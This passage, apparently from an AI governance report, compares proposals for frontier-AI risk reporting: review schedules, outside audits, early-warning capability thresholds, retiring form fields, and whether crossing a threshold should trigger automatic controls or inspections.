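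| Proposal | Trial | Review | Checks on answers | Retirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mehta | Voluntary pilot | At least yearly, with emergency revisions | Outside audits; the developer's score beside a standard one | New versions of the form, but no test for dropping a field |
| Sarma and colleagues | Developers start measuring research automation in a shareable format | Continuous tracking, with triggers for rethinking policy | Evaluation outside the developers, with secret test questions | New tests replace saturated ones |
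| Brundage and colleagues | Pilots of the most demanding audits | Yearly or half-yearly for slow-changing things, continuous for fast ones | Random samples of logs; comparison of public and private documents | Findings lapse when their assumptions no longer hold |

Retiring a form field gets the least attention. Brundage and colleagues come closest to an automatic rule for this, but their rule applies to an auditor's conclusions. A regulator could extend it to form fields by writing down the assumptions behind each field, for example that people read most of what agents produce, and suspending the field when one of them stops being true.

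Other proposals focus on choosing indicators and thresholds. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) pairs indicators of risk, such as a model's capabilities, with indicators of whether safeguards are working, and sets thresholds for both. It also includes signs from outside the developer, such as growing criminal use of language models, which the developer's own records may not show.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer's plan for early-warning tests, with an alert threshold low enough that a model should trigger it before reaching a dangerous level of capability between rounds of tests. If the dangerous level is a score of 80 and scores rise by 5 points between rounds, the threshold has to be 75. If progress doubles in speed, the developer has to lower the threshold to 70 or test twice as often. The paper also recommends tracking more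 than capabilities.

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assesses countries instead of companies, using 130 detailed indicators drawn from public information. One is whether a country has a national AI safety institute. Researchers can easily update an indicator like this, but they can't learn from a founding document whether the institute does good work.

The proposals also differ over what should happen when an indicator crosses a threshold. Mehta wants some controls to tighten automatically, because discovering a risk doesn't ensure that anyone acts on it. Sarma and colleagues warn against automatic "trip wires". They argue that AI systems have already passed professional exams and other milestones without dramatic changes in policy, and that people can't foresee which thresholds will matter or what the right response will be. But they suggest triggers for rethinking plans,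 such as AI automating more than 50% of AI research. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its research and development in August, which would be about half that level, though leading work may not be the same as automating it.

An automatic inspection would be a reasonable compromise. It would ensure that someone responds to the warning, and a false alarm would take only a few days of an inspector's time. An automatic halt to training could cost the developer a lot of money, which would give it a much stronger reason to keep its answers just below the threshold.
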